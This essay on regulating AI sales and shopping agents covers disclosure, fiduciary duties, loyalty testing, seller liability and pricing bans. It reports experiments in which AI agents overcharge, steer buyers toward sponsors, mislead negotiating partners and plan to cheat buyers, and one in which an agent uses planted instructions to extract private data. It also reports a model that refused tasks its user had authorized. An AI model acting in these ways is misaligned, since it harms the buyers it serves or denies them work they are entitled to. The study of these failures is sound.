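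By contrast, disclosing that Claude was always selfish didn't increase the total gains. It protected buyers, who went to human sellers or left the market. Buyers' average rose from 1.2 points to 2.1, while sellers' average fell from 1.9 to 1.1. Sellers earned the most when their agent was selfish and buyers didn't know, so they can't be relied on to volunteer the information.

Disclosing the objective made no significant difference under liability, which already required sellers to solve the buyer's problem. Liability alone also did more good than disclosure. Disclosure seems most useful where courts can't easily tell whether the seller solved the problem, which is common with credence goods.

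The experiment makes disclosure look easier than it would be in practice. The sellers didn't know that buyers might see their choice of objective, so they had no reason to choose one to impress them. Each objective was a single sentence, and it governed Claude's behavior. A commercial agent may have pages of instructions, and its behavior also depends on its training. A garage could publish an instruction to put the customer first while renting a model trained on millions of conversations to close sales. Someone independent would have to test how the agent behaves, not just read its instructions.

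An honest statement of the objective can also leave out something buyers care about. For example, Claude still overcharged under liability when it was instructed to maximize the total payoff.

Current law falls far short of requiring sales agents to disclose why they recommend a product or service to a particular buyer. The closest duty is probably a European rule that online marketplaces must explain the main factors that determine how they rank products. A marketplace can comply by publishing a general page about relevance, price and popularity, from which a driver would learn very little about why an agent recommends replacing her brake discs.

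### How disclosure can backfire

Disclosure can leave buyers worse off than no disclosure. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed this in 2005 with jars of coins. One student saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, with advice from another student who had seen it up close. Some advisers were paid more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high.

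Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than guessers who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

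Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning.

In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

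Other studies have found that disclosure can be harmless or even helpful. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters ran a similar experiment in which revealing the adviser's interests made little difference. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when the person receiving the advice could pay to have a dishonest adviser punished. Sah and Loewenstein themselves reported in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. The jar-of-coins experiment therefore shows what can happen when advisers can't avoid a conflict and face no penalty, a situation that many but not all sales agents are in.

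An AI agent presumably doesn't feel less guilty after a disclosure, and few customers will worry about offending it. But it could still learn to exaggerate as the advisers did, even if nobody asked it to. If a company trains its agent on sales made with the label showing, it will reward whatever messages work despite the label. The assistants in the bookshop didn't push noticeably harder when the sponsored books had labels, but nobody had trained them to sell labeled books.

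Disclosure can also distract buyers from the price. In 2004, the FTC economists James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo asked more than 500 recent mortgage customers which of two loans was cheaper. When a broker offered the cheaper loan, about 90% identified it correctly. When the paperwork also revealed what the broker would earn, only about 60 to 75% did. Many apparently counted the broker's pay as an extra cost, although the price of the loan already included it. A driver who learns that an agent earns a commission might make the same mistake and choose a garage that pays no commission but charges $100 more.

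### When a buyer can act on a disclosure

A disclosure is useful only if it could change what the buyer does next. The driver with the $480 quote gains little from learning that she is talking to an AI, because she still doesn't know whether her discs are worn or what other garages charge. If she learns that the price depends on her personal data, she could get another quote, but that would take a morning, which she values at $60. Unless she expects to save more than that, she may as well ignore the notice.

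If the garage had to tell her that its customers paid an average of $400 for the same repair last month, she would know she might save about $80, and she could immediately ask the agent to match the average. For the discs, the most useful disclosure would be their measured thickness alongside the carmaker's limit. She couldn't check the measurement herself, but another garage could, and a mechanic who knows this has a reason to record the true number.

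The FTC suggests that informed shoppers could use private browsing, hide their location or avoid stores that personalize prices. These steps may work against a website that tracks browsing, but they don't help someone who has already told the agent that she needs her car tomorrow. She can't take that back if the notice arrives with the quote, so a disclosure about the use of personal data should come before the conversation starts.

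Buyers with no alternative are the easiest to overcharge and the least able to use a disclosure, whenever it comes. In the FTC's examples, companies charge more because the customer can't leave home, has to be at a funeral or has no rival's app on her phone. These customers would learn from a disclosure that the seller is taking advantage of their situation, but they still wouldn't have another seller.

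## Fiduciary duties

Unlike disclosure, which leaves the buyer to protect herself, a fiduciary duty requires someone else to put her interests first, even if she reads nothing and has no alternative. This duty suits agents that advise buyers or act for them, but makes little sense for an ordinary shop. It seems to have improved the advice people get on annuities, at a modest cost. It did less for home sellers, who couldn't tell when their agent had let them down. AI agents may be easier to check than people because a tester can repeat the same purchase with the same agent and change only who pays its maker.

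### Loyalty and care

The two main fiduciary duties are loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting in the client's interest and not profiting at her expense. Care means doing the job with reasonable skill and diligence. Suppose a buyer hires a mechanic to inspect a used car. The mechanic breaches the duty of loyalty if he takes $100 from the seller to call the car sound, and the duty of care if he forgets to look at the brakes.

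*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of a disloyal AI agent. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, even though the user got the item within her budget. If the agent had missed the cheaper offer, she would have lost the same $25, but the question would be whether it had searched carefully enough.

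A client doesn't have to prove that disloyalty harmed her because, as *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) points out, a conflict of interest breaches the duty of loyalty whether or not it does any damage. This helps clients who buy credence goods. A driver may never be able to show that her old brake discs were fine, but she might be able to show that her adviser took a secret commission on the new ones.

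An ordinary seller owes no fiduciary duty to a buyer who is deciding what to buy. A garage selling brake discs may not lie to a customer and must fit the discs competently, but it doesn't have to tell her that a nearby shop is cheaper. Any price above cost favors the seller over the buyer, so a garage that had to put its customers' interests first could hardly stay in business.

Ignorance alone doesn't create a fiduciary relationship. Mechanics usually know more about cars than their customers do, but that doesn't make them fiduciaries. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) uses the example of a doctor, who could easily exploit a patient's lack of expertise. But the patient also goes to the doctor for advice, and expects that advice to serve her. *Financial Advisor or Investment Salesperson* (2017), an advocacy report on the investment industry, similarly argues that people expect salespeople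 to look out for themselves and advisers to put clients first. It criticizes some self-described financial advisers for claiming to be one or the other depending on which suits the context.

### Who would owe them

The garage's chat agent is there to sell, even when its advice is good. The case for a fiduciary duty would be stronger if the garage called it "your personal car adviser" and urged drivers to rely on it. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) suggests having a general assistant compare brands without favoring any merchant, while merchants who want to sell run a separate, openly commercial agent. Most shops would probably accept this, since relabeling an agent would cost them much less than making it loyal to the buyer.

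Assistants that earn money from sponsors are harder to classify. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), Google shows ads around and sometimes inside its AI search summaries, and OpenAI tests ads below ChatGPT's answers for some users. Anthropic says that Claude will stay free of ads and that advertisers won't influence its answers. An ad below an answer doesn't breach a duty of loyalty if the answer would have been the same without it. In the e-book experiment, sponsorship changed the advice, which a duty of loyalty would forbid even if most readers were happy with their books.

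The clearest candidate for a fiduciary duty is an AI agent that a buyer sends to shop or bargain for her. A person who did that job would owe her loyalty automatically, but software can't. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), explains that software isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They want the duty to fall on the companies that develop and run the agent. They think this will take a statute or regulation, because they doubt that courts will impose the duty under existing law, which requires the client to control the agent's actions directly.

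The companies haven't volunteered. In April 2026, Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and all left users with much of the risk of relying on the answers. Paying for a premium version generally didn't change this. (Greenwood also notes that Consumer Reports, which campaigns for loyal AI agents, rules out any fiduciary relationship in its own user agreement.)

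### Information fiduciaries

The legal scholar Jack Balkin made the best-known case for extending these duties to technology companies. In 2016 he argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should count as "information fiduciaries". These companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and can't monitor what they do with the data. The companies also encourage users to trust them. This leaves users vulnerable much as patients are to their doctors, so Balkin wanted the companies to owe them duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. These duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from advertising, but it couldn't use what it knew about people to betray them.

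Balkin's idea also offers a way around the constitutional challenges that US pricing laws have faced. A doctor who sells a patient's secrets can't easily defend himself on free speech grounds. If a sales agent's company were an information fiduciary, the law might similarly stop it from raising a driver's price because she mentioned needing her car tomorrow. The garage could still sell her brakes at a profit, so a duty limited to the buyer's information could apply to sellers that couldn't accept a full duty of loyalty.

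In 2019, Lina Khan, who later led the FTC, and David Pozen objected that a company's directors can't also be loyal to users when they already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If the company earns its money by tracking users and holding their attention for advertisers, every step to protect users may cost shareholders money. Khan and Pozen compared such a company to a doctor who earns his living by letting businesses market to his patients. They thought a duty mild enough to leave that business intact would do little, and feared it would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

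Balkin replied in 2020 that directors' duty to shareholders has never included a duty to break the law. Just as a factory's directors have to pursue profit within pollution limits, a technology company's directors would have to pursue it within their duties to users. He saw no reason why lawmakers couldn't impose such duties and also enforce competition law. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in healthcare and finance already manage duties to both clients and shareholders.

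Balkin seems right about the law. But Khan and Pozen's objection still holds as a prediction of how companies will behave, since a company that profits from disloyalty will keep looking for forms of it that nobody notices. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* makes a related point about AI developers. Correcting a model's behavior can improve its answers, but the company keeps the same interest and still controls the next round of training. This is a reason to look at who pays the company behind a shopping agent, as well as what the agent recommends. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less to gain from the $450 offer than one that takes a fee from sellers.

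### Bills and contracts for loyal agents

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would give people the right to send AI agents to large online platforms on their behalf. In return, the companies providing those agents would have to register with the FTC and accept duties much like a fiduciary's. The bill is still in committee.

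The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines those duties. An agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and avoid foreseeable harm to her. It couldn't use her data for advertising. Terms of service couldn't waive any of these duties. Without that rule, companies would probably add a waiver to the terms that Greenwood reviewed. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

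The draft's wording on loyalty is odd, however, because it prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", even though a commission would benefit the agent's maker. The clauses on harm and reasonable expectations would probably still cover the $450 purchase, but naming the company would be safer. The draft also covers only agents that deal with platforms that have more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it would not apply to the garage's chat agent or to a driver's agent that bargains with the garage directly.

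Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty that would start with regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and could not let the agent steer users toward partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They would need users' consent to use data for anything beyond the users' instructions, and again before certain high-stakes actions. The brief warns against relying on private lawsuits, because users can't see the steering and usually lose too little money to justify suing.

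Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, would apply the standard to AI agents more broadly, including ones that book flights or order groceries. They expect companies to object that AI is too complex for anyone to guarantee its loyalty, and reply that this would be an argument against releasing the agents, not against regulating them. The reply is too strong if it requires a guarantee, since nobody can guarantee a human broker's loyalty either. The draft bill more realistically requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply.

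Greenwood suggests that companies promise specific behavior in their contracts rather than wait for a law. For example, a company could promise that payments from sellers won't influence its recommendations unless it discloses the payments. Companies that sell software to lawyers already accept limited duties of this kind, because their customers could otherwise lose the legal protection for confidential communications. Such promises could also become a selling point for shopping agents. Consumer Reports has published a standard under which AI financial products must make the consumer's financial interests their primary objective. The weakness of voluntary promises is that the buyers who know least about the problem are also the least likely to pay extra for a solution.

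### What the duty did for human advisers

The best evidence that a fiduciary duty can improve advice comes from annuities, savings contracts that usually pay an income in retirement and have complicated fees. Courts in some US states treat the brokers who sell them as fiduciaries, while brokers in other states only have to recommend something suitable. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025; described in the trade newspaper Investment Executive) uses this difference to study every sale of one large company's annuities from 2008 to 2015. The duty raised investors' risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points, or about $250 a year on a $100,000 investment.

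Part of the change was in what brokers sold. According to Retirement Income Journal's *Do Fiduciary Rules Work or Do They Backfire*, investors in states with the duty bought fewer variable annuities, whose value depends on the underlying investments, and more fixed ones. The variable annuities they did buy offered more investment options and higher returns. Padi speculated that the risk of lawsuits might affect how firms train their brokers. A company facing similar lawsuits over its AI agent could retrain the agent much faster than a brokerage can retrain its staff.

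Levitt and Syverson (2005) found in *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* that real-estate agents got better prices for themselves than for their clients, although Owens and Law cite these agents as an example of people whom agency law keeps from serving conflicting interests. The data covered 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* In about 3,300 of those sales, the agent owned the home. These homes sold for about 3.7% more than comparable ones and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

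The agents' commission explains why. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, but an agent who sells it for a client typically keeps only 1.5% of the price, so the increase would earn the agent about $167. That is little pay for another week and a half of showings, so the agent has a reason to recommend the first decent offer. Some of the gap could reflect upkeep that the data didn't capture, but the gap was larger where agents had a greater advantage in information, as one would expect if they were exploiting it.

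These real estate agents' conflict of interest came from an ordinary commission that every client had agreed to, and no client could prove that her house would have sold for more. A duty of loyalty is easier to enforce against an agent who takes a secret payment than against one who makes too little effort. An AI agent that earns its maker a fee on every completed purchase would have a similar conflict, because the fee rewards closing a deal rather than looking for a better one.

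Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to financial advisers in the Boston area. The advisers tended to push clients who already had diversified, low-fee portfolios toward actively managed funds with higher fees, and they often encouraged clients who were chasing past returns. The study shows how far advisers' incentives can distort their advice, but it doesn't show how much a stricter duty would have helped.

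### Higher costs and lost advice

A fiduciary duty can also drive advisers out of the market. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that 16% fewer of the affected firms entered where the duty applied. If the duty mainly adds paperwork and legal fees, it drives out honest small firms along with the rest, but if it mainly makes bad advice more expensive to give, the worst firms leave. Their model suggests that both happened, and that a stricter duty would keep improving the advice. Another version of the study reports no fall in total annuity sales, so investors apparently didn't lose access to annuities.

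Losing an adviser hurts only if the client would do worse alone. John Chalmers and Jonathan Reuter studied a retirement plan for Oregon's public universities that stopped offering new members access to brokers. The members most likely to have used a broker turned to target-date funds, which adjust their mix of investments as retirement approaches. Brokers' clients had been earning less than they would have in such funds, partly because of fees averaging 0.9% a year. But those members had a good default option, which is not available to a driver who needs advice about grinding brakes.

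People who use free AI agents are the most likely to lose out. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's restrictions on advertising and profiling to push companies toward subscriptions or flat fees. Allowing ads that don't influence the agent's choices or use the buyer's data could keep some agents free. Registration and audits would also burden small companies more than Google, which could leave buyers with fewer independent agents.

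Agents could also become too cautious. Greenwood tested OpenAI's older gpt-4o-mini with a contract that listed its fiduciary duties. The model sometimes refused tasks that its user had authorized, to avoid exceeding its authority. A shopping agent that asks permission for every routine purchase would save its user no time and give her very little protection.

### How to check an agent's loyalty

An auditor can prove little from the agent's instructions, because telling a model to serve only the customer can backfire. In flight tests by Wu and colleagues, that instruction often raised GPT-5.1's rate of sponsored recommendations above 90%.

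Payments are more informative, because the company's accounts will show any deal with the seller who charges $450, even if the agent's instructions never mention it. The company's interests can also influence the agent much earlier, through training. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* therefore calls for independent reviews of training and testing, and for written reasons whenever a company puts user engagement ahead of users' interests.

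Logs can show that an agent betrayed its user in a particular case, as long as they include the offers it rejected. If the agent bought an item for $450, a record of the purchase alone wouldn't show that it had also found one for $425. The June draft would require real-time records of the actions an agent takes for a user, but it isn't clear that passing over a cheaper offer would count as an action.

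The most direct check is to repeat a request and change only the payment. Wu and colleagues came close to this by varying both the sponsor's commission, from 1% to 20%, and the traveler's wealth, from $400 to $200,000. They modeled the log-odds that an AI would recommend the sponsored flight as

α + β(*c*<sub>n</sub> − *c*<sub>s</sub>)/*w* + γ*rc*<sub>s</sub>

Here *c*<sub>s</sub> is the sponsored fare, *c*<sub>n</sub> the ordinary fare, *w* the traveler's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The size of β shows how much weight the model gives to the traveler's money, and γ shows how much it gives to the company's. The baseline, α, is any remaining tendency to favor the sponsored flight.

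Most models had a moderate or high baseline but responded inconsistently to the commission rate. With step-by-step reasoning, the estimated baseline was 0 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 1 for Grok 4.1 Fast. The models apparently favored sponsors in general because of their instructions, without calculating what each sale would earn. A test that only varies the commission could therefore miss most of the bias. Testers should also remove the sponsorship and see whether the recommendation changes.

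In Greenwood's own test, the model passed every check for whether sellers' payments had influenced it, but that score can mislead because only 3 of the 47 scenarios included such a check.

Much larger tests exist for bargaining, where the pressure comes from the other side of the deal. *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) tested AI agents in 252 situations, such as disputes over refunds and deposits, and used seven different tactics against them in each. Software checked the logs for breaches of duties such as loyalty, confidentiality and staying within the user's authority. Overall, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, with individual models ranging from 18% to 96%. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded without a breach 92% of the time, so the task was achievable. Agents that closed more deals also tended to comply better with their duties, but closing a deal did not mean that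 an agent had complied.

Many such failures are probably closer to carelessness than to betrayal. An agent that reveals its user's spending limit helps only the seller. In this test, one sentence revealing the limit wiped out the user's entire gain, because the researchers had programmed the other side to exploit it. Better instructions didn't help the one model the researchers tried them on. Training may work better. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that after small models practiced against opponents that tried to extract information, the share of their replies that leaked any fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. But that kind of training wouldn't fix an agent whose maker wants it to favor a sponsor.

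### What a loyal agent owes the other side

An agent's duty of loyalty doesn't permit it to say whatever would help the client. For comparison, the American Bar Association's model rules forbid American lawyers to make false statements of material fact to anyone. Under the official comments, however, claims made in negotiations about price and about what a client would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore usually say that her client won't take less than $500 when he would take $400, but she can't invent a rival bidder.

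Anthropic asks more of Claude. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model, Anthropic tells Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements. If a driver would pay up to $510, her agent could offer $420 without revealing her limit, but it couldn't say that $420 was all she had.

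This kind of honesty may hurt clients less than it seems. In the grocery experiments, the prices that agents offered mattered more than what they said, so an honest agent could still do well by making an ambitious first offer. But Claude doesn't always meet this standard. In the same experiments, Claude agents that knew both sides' limits tended to mislead the other side about their own.

Under Claude's constitution, a driver who chats with a garage's Claude-based agent is a user, not an opponent. The garage may limit what Claude helps her with, but it may not turn Claude against her basic interests, for example by having it deceive her or create false urgency. This gives her some protection against manipulation, but it is a company's policy for its own model and doesn't give her the rights of a client.

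Anthropic seems to think negotiation needs more detailed rules. iFeng's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of an October 2026 *Financial Times* story, reports that the company asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. Anthropic declined to comment, but people familiar with its thinking said it was considering how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious the agent should be of the other side. It wants agents to be wary but not paranoid. Agents have some reason to be wary. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, and in one of them an agent tried to use planted instructions to make the other reveal private information.

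An experiment that Anthropic ran in September shows why it is hard for a loyal agent to be fair. Employees gave their agents ranked lists of books they wanted, and the agents traded with one another. Agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their users wanted less so that everyone would get a book.

An agent that gives up its user's first choice to help a stranger is giving away something that isn't its own, so under ordinary agency law it would need her permission, though many people would approve of the same generosity among colleagues. Anthropic has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, and a user could naturally give permission there. Without her permission, a loyal agent should be honest with the stranger and still try to get the book.

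## Seller liability and bans on practices

A notice leaves the driver to judge the garage's offer, and a duty of loyalty wouldn't normally apply to the garage. Some advocates would therefore rather regulate what sellers do to buyers than what they tell them. On prices, EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* calls the state's disclosure law a good first step but says that a ban would protect consumers much more effectively. Similar reasoning supports making a garage pay when its repair fails or its agent says something false. The buyer doesn't have to read or understand anything beforehand, but someone has to establish afterwards what the seller did, which is often very hard with credence goods.

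### What liability changes

Suppose the driver's brake discs are cracked. Fitting new pads and discs costs the garage $350, and fitting pads alone costs $150. If she pays $480 either way, the garage gains $200 by leaving the cracked discs in place. Liability removes that gain if she comes back, which she probably will because her brakes will still grind. The garage then has to fit the discs at its own expense and repeat some of the labor.

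If the garage replaces sound discs, it owes the driver nothing, because the brakes work. Liability can even encourage needless work. Suppose the mechanic thinks the old discs have a 10% chance of causing trouble within a year, and a free second repair would cost the garage $400. New discs then save the garage $40 on average, and the driver pays for them. Doctors who order extra tests for fear of lawsuits face a similar incentive.

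Liability for results also doesn't limit what the seller charges. In Erlei's credence-goods markets, it forced Claude to solve every buyer's problem, but Claude still charged all of them for the major treatment.

Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on its size and on how often victims can prove their case. If cheating earns the seller *g*, and a victim has a probability *q* of proving it and making the seller pay *F*, cheating is profitable only when *g* > *qF*. Suppose a garage earns an extra $100 by selling a driver brake discs she doesn't need, and one such driver in twenty can prove it. A $280 refund would cost the garage an average of $14 per cheated driver. To deter the fraud, the penalty would have to exceed $2,000.

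The law can also raise *q*. California, for example, generally lets customers take home the parts a garage replaced if they ask when they order the work, so another mechanic can measure the old discs.

### Sellers who stake money on their claims

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a form of liability that sellers take on voluntarily. Ten AI sellers and ten AI buyers, running on OpenAI's older GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost the seller $4, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. The platform fixed the prices, but a seller could advertise a low-quality product as a high-quality one. This deception earned the seller $6, compared with $4 for an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers discovered the true quality only after paying. They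 could leave a good or bad rating, which became public after a delay.

In another version of the market, sellers could back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit, which the researchers call a warrant. A buyer who received a fake could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit, which turned the seller's $6 profit into a $2 loss. On average, a seller earns 6 − 8*q* dollars on a fake with a warrant, where *q* is the chance of a challenge. That is less than the $4 profit from an honest sale whenever buyers challenge more than a quarter of these fakes.

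The researchers also questioned sellers about their plans before they acted. In markets that relied on ratings alone, they measured how often sellers intended to exploit five weaknesses:

- **Leaving.** Cheating near the end, when a bad rating no longer matters (100%).
- **Starting again.** Escaping a bad record by taking a new identity (63%).
- **The opening rounds.** Cheating before buyers have any ratings to look at (43%).
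- **Uneven stakes.** Earning good ratings on cheap products, then cheating on expensive ones (23%).
- **The delay.** Cheating again before the latest bad ratings appear (16%).

The sellers had instructions to maximize profit and could advertise any quality they liked, but nothing in the instructions suggested cheating. Some of these ideas may have come from the questions, although human sellers behave in similar ways. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay that found a 44% rise in negative feedback before sellers left the site.

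Warrants cut the average number of fakes sold per run from 45.8 to 14.0, while total sales rose from 357 to 462. Fakes fell from about 13% of sales to 3%. Buyers' total gains rose from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profits rose from $1,234 to $1,625.

Warrants seem to have worked entirely by deterrence. An honest sale splits the gain equally, while an unchallenged fake leaves the seller $10 better off than the buyer. In the markets with warrants, sellers earned $140 more than buyers, exactly what 14 unchallenged fakes would produce. Buyers apparently never collected a deposit, so the fakes that were still sold must have had no warrant or gone to buyers who didn't challenge them.

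Ratings could have little effect in this experiment because the buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, so a bad rating didn't reduce a seller's sales. The results also varied a lot for unclear reasons. In a further test, Lei and colleagues let sellers message one another and put them under financial pressure. Fakes in the markets without warrants then fell to between 7 and 10 per run, a bigger drop than warrants had produced. Adding warrants nearly eliminated fakes when the pressure came from platform fees or debt, but made little difference in a price war (8.0 fakes compared with 9.8). These comparisons are rough because each version was run only five times.

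Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*. They ran about 5,000 rounds of sales with 250 human participants and found that staked claims limited deception by AI sellers.

The simulation's buyers always learned what they had bought, which is its main weakness when applied to repairs. The driver has nothing to challenge unless someone tells her that her old discs were fine. A garage could stake $300 on its measurement of the discs, and she could pay another garage $20 to check it. If needless discs earn the first garage $100, more than one cheated driver in three would have to check before the fraud stopped paying. Prices in the simulation were also fixed, so sellers couldn't overcharge for a genuine product, and the simulation doesn't test whether warrants would prevent that.

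### Who answers for what an agent says

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said travelers could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the week, but Air Canada refused to pay.

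In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), who decided the case for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including 651 in damages.

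The case has modest legal weight despite its fame. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development of the law on automated tools. Moffatt won because Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company that tests its agent thoroughly might escape liability for a rare mistake. Because Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, the ruling doesn't settle whether a well-written disclaimer would have protected it.

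Some US states have since barred businesses from blaming AI as a legal defense. Under Utah's 2024 law, a business can't defend itself against a consumer protection claim by saying that generative AI made the statement. Since January 2026, California has prohibited companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A garage that rents its agent may want the agent's maker to share the cost of liability. Two rulings from 2025 suggest that makers can be liable too, though neither ruling was final or involved a sale. In May, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose companion chatbot she blamed for her son's death. In September, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding.

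Liability for false statements helps most when the buyer can prove the statements were false. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chat, and the airline's web page contradicted it. A driver may have a record of the agent's claim that her brake discs were worn, but no evidence of their condition. Much of the steering in the e-book experiment also involved no false statements, so this liability would not cover it.

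### Bans on personalized pricing

Maryland was the first US state to restrict personalized grocery prices, with a law that took effect on October 1, 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *Maryland Enacts Law on Personalized Food Pricing* (2026), grocers and delivery services may not use "dynamic pricing" to charge more for certain foods unless the customer consents or another exception applies. Particle.news' *Maryland Enacts First U.S. Ban on Personalized Grocery Pricing* reports that the law covers only delivery services and supermarkets of at least 15,000 square feet, and makes exceptions for promotions, loyalty programs, subscriptions and geography. Consumer Reports (2026) says that industry-backed changes left the law with too many loopholes and weak enforcement. The loyalty exception looks especially generous, because a supermarket could raise its shelf prices and give each member a different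 discount.

Other states soon followed:

- **Connecticut.** The state has combined prohibitions with disclosure duties, according to Proskauer's *From Data Brokers to DNA* (2026). EPIC's *Connecticut Is Second State to Enact Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026) considers the law better than Maryland's in both scope and enforcement.
- **New Jersey.** Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a ban aimed at grocery prices in July. ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) calls it one of the strongest in the country.
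- **Colorado.** The governor vetoed a bill on June 2, according to the shopping-center trade group ICSC.

New York's legislature has passed a much broader bill, the One Fair Price Act, which would apply to nearly all businesses. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup* lists exceptions for loyalty programs, promotions, military and senior discounts, and discounts based only on past purchases. Fines would reach $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, or the seller's profits from the violation if those are greater. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill. On November 12, the New York City Council approved its own ban. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* says the ban forbids companies from using personal data to offer customers different prices for the same goods or services.

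A ban on using personal data would not cover a random price test like the one Instacart says it ran. It would probably cover a garage that raises its quote because a driver typed that she needs her car tomorrow, at least if the law counts her message as personal data.

### Unfair and manipulative practices

US federal law has no specific ban on personalized prices, although the FTC has proposed a policy on disclosing them. Section 5 of the FTC Act also prohibits unfair practices, which are those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. An agent that invents a safety problem to sell brake discs would easily meet this test. Personalized pricing is a harder case, because a court would have to weigh Ana's extra $20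 against Cara's discount.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. It can order the company to stop and seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order. Buyers can't sue under Section 5 themselves.

The European Union has a broader law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling by any trader before, during and after a sale (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It also lists practices that are always illegal, such as rushing a customer into a decision by falsely saying that an offer will end very soon. In cross-border cases, each country must set its maximum fine at 4% or more of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

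Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems from using purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. The ban applies only if that choice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation has the same harm threshold. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An agent that talks a struggling family into a ruinous loan might break these rules, but one that sells a driver $280 brake discs they don't need probably wouldn't.

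On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a Digital Fairness Act that would apply directly in every member state. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the act would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The ban would cover every trader with an online interface, while the comparable current rule covers only online platforms. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

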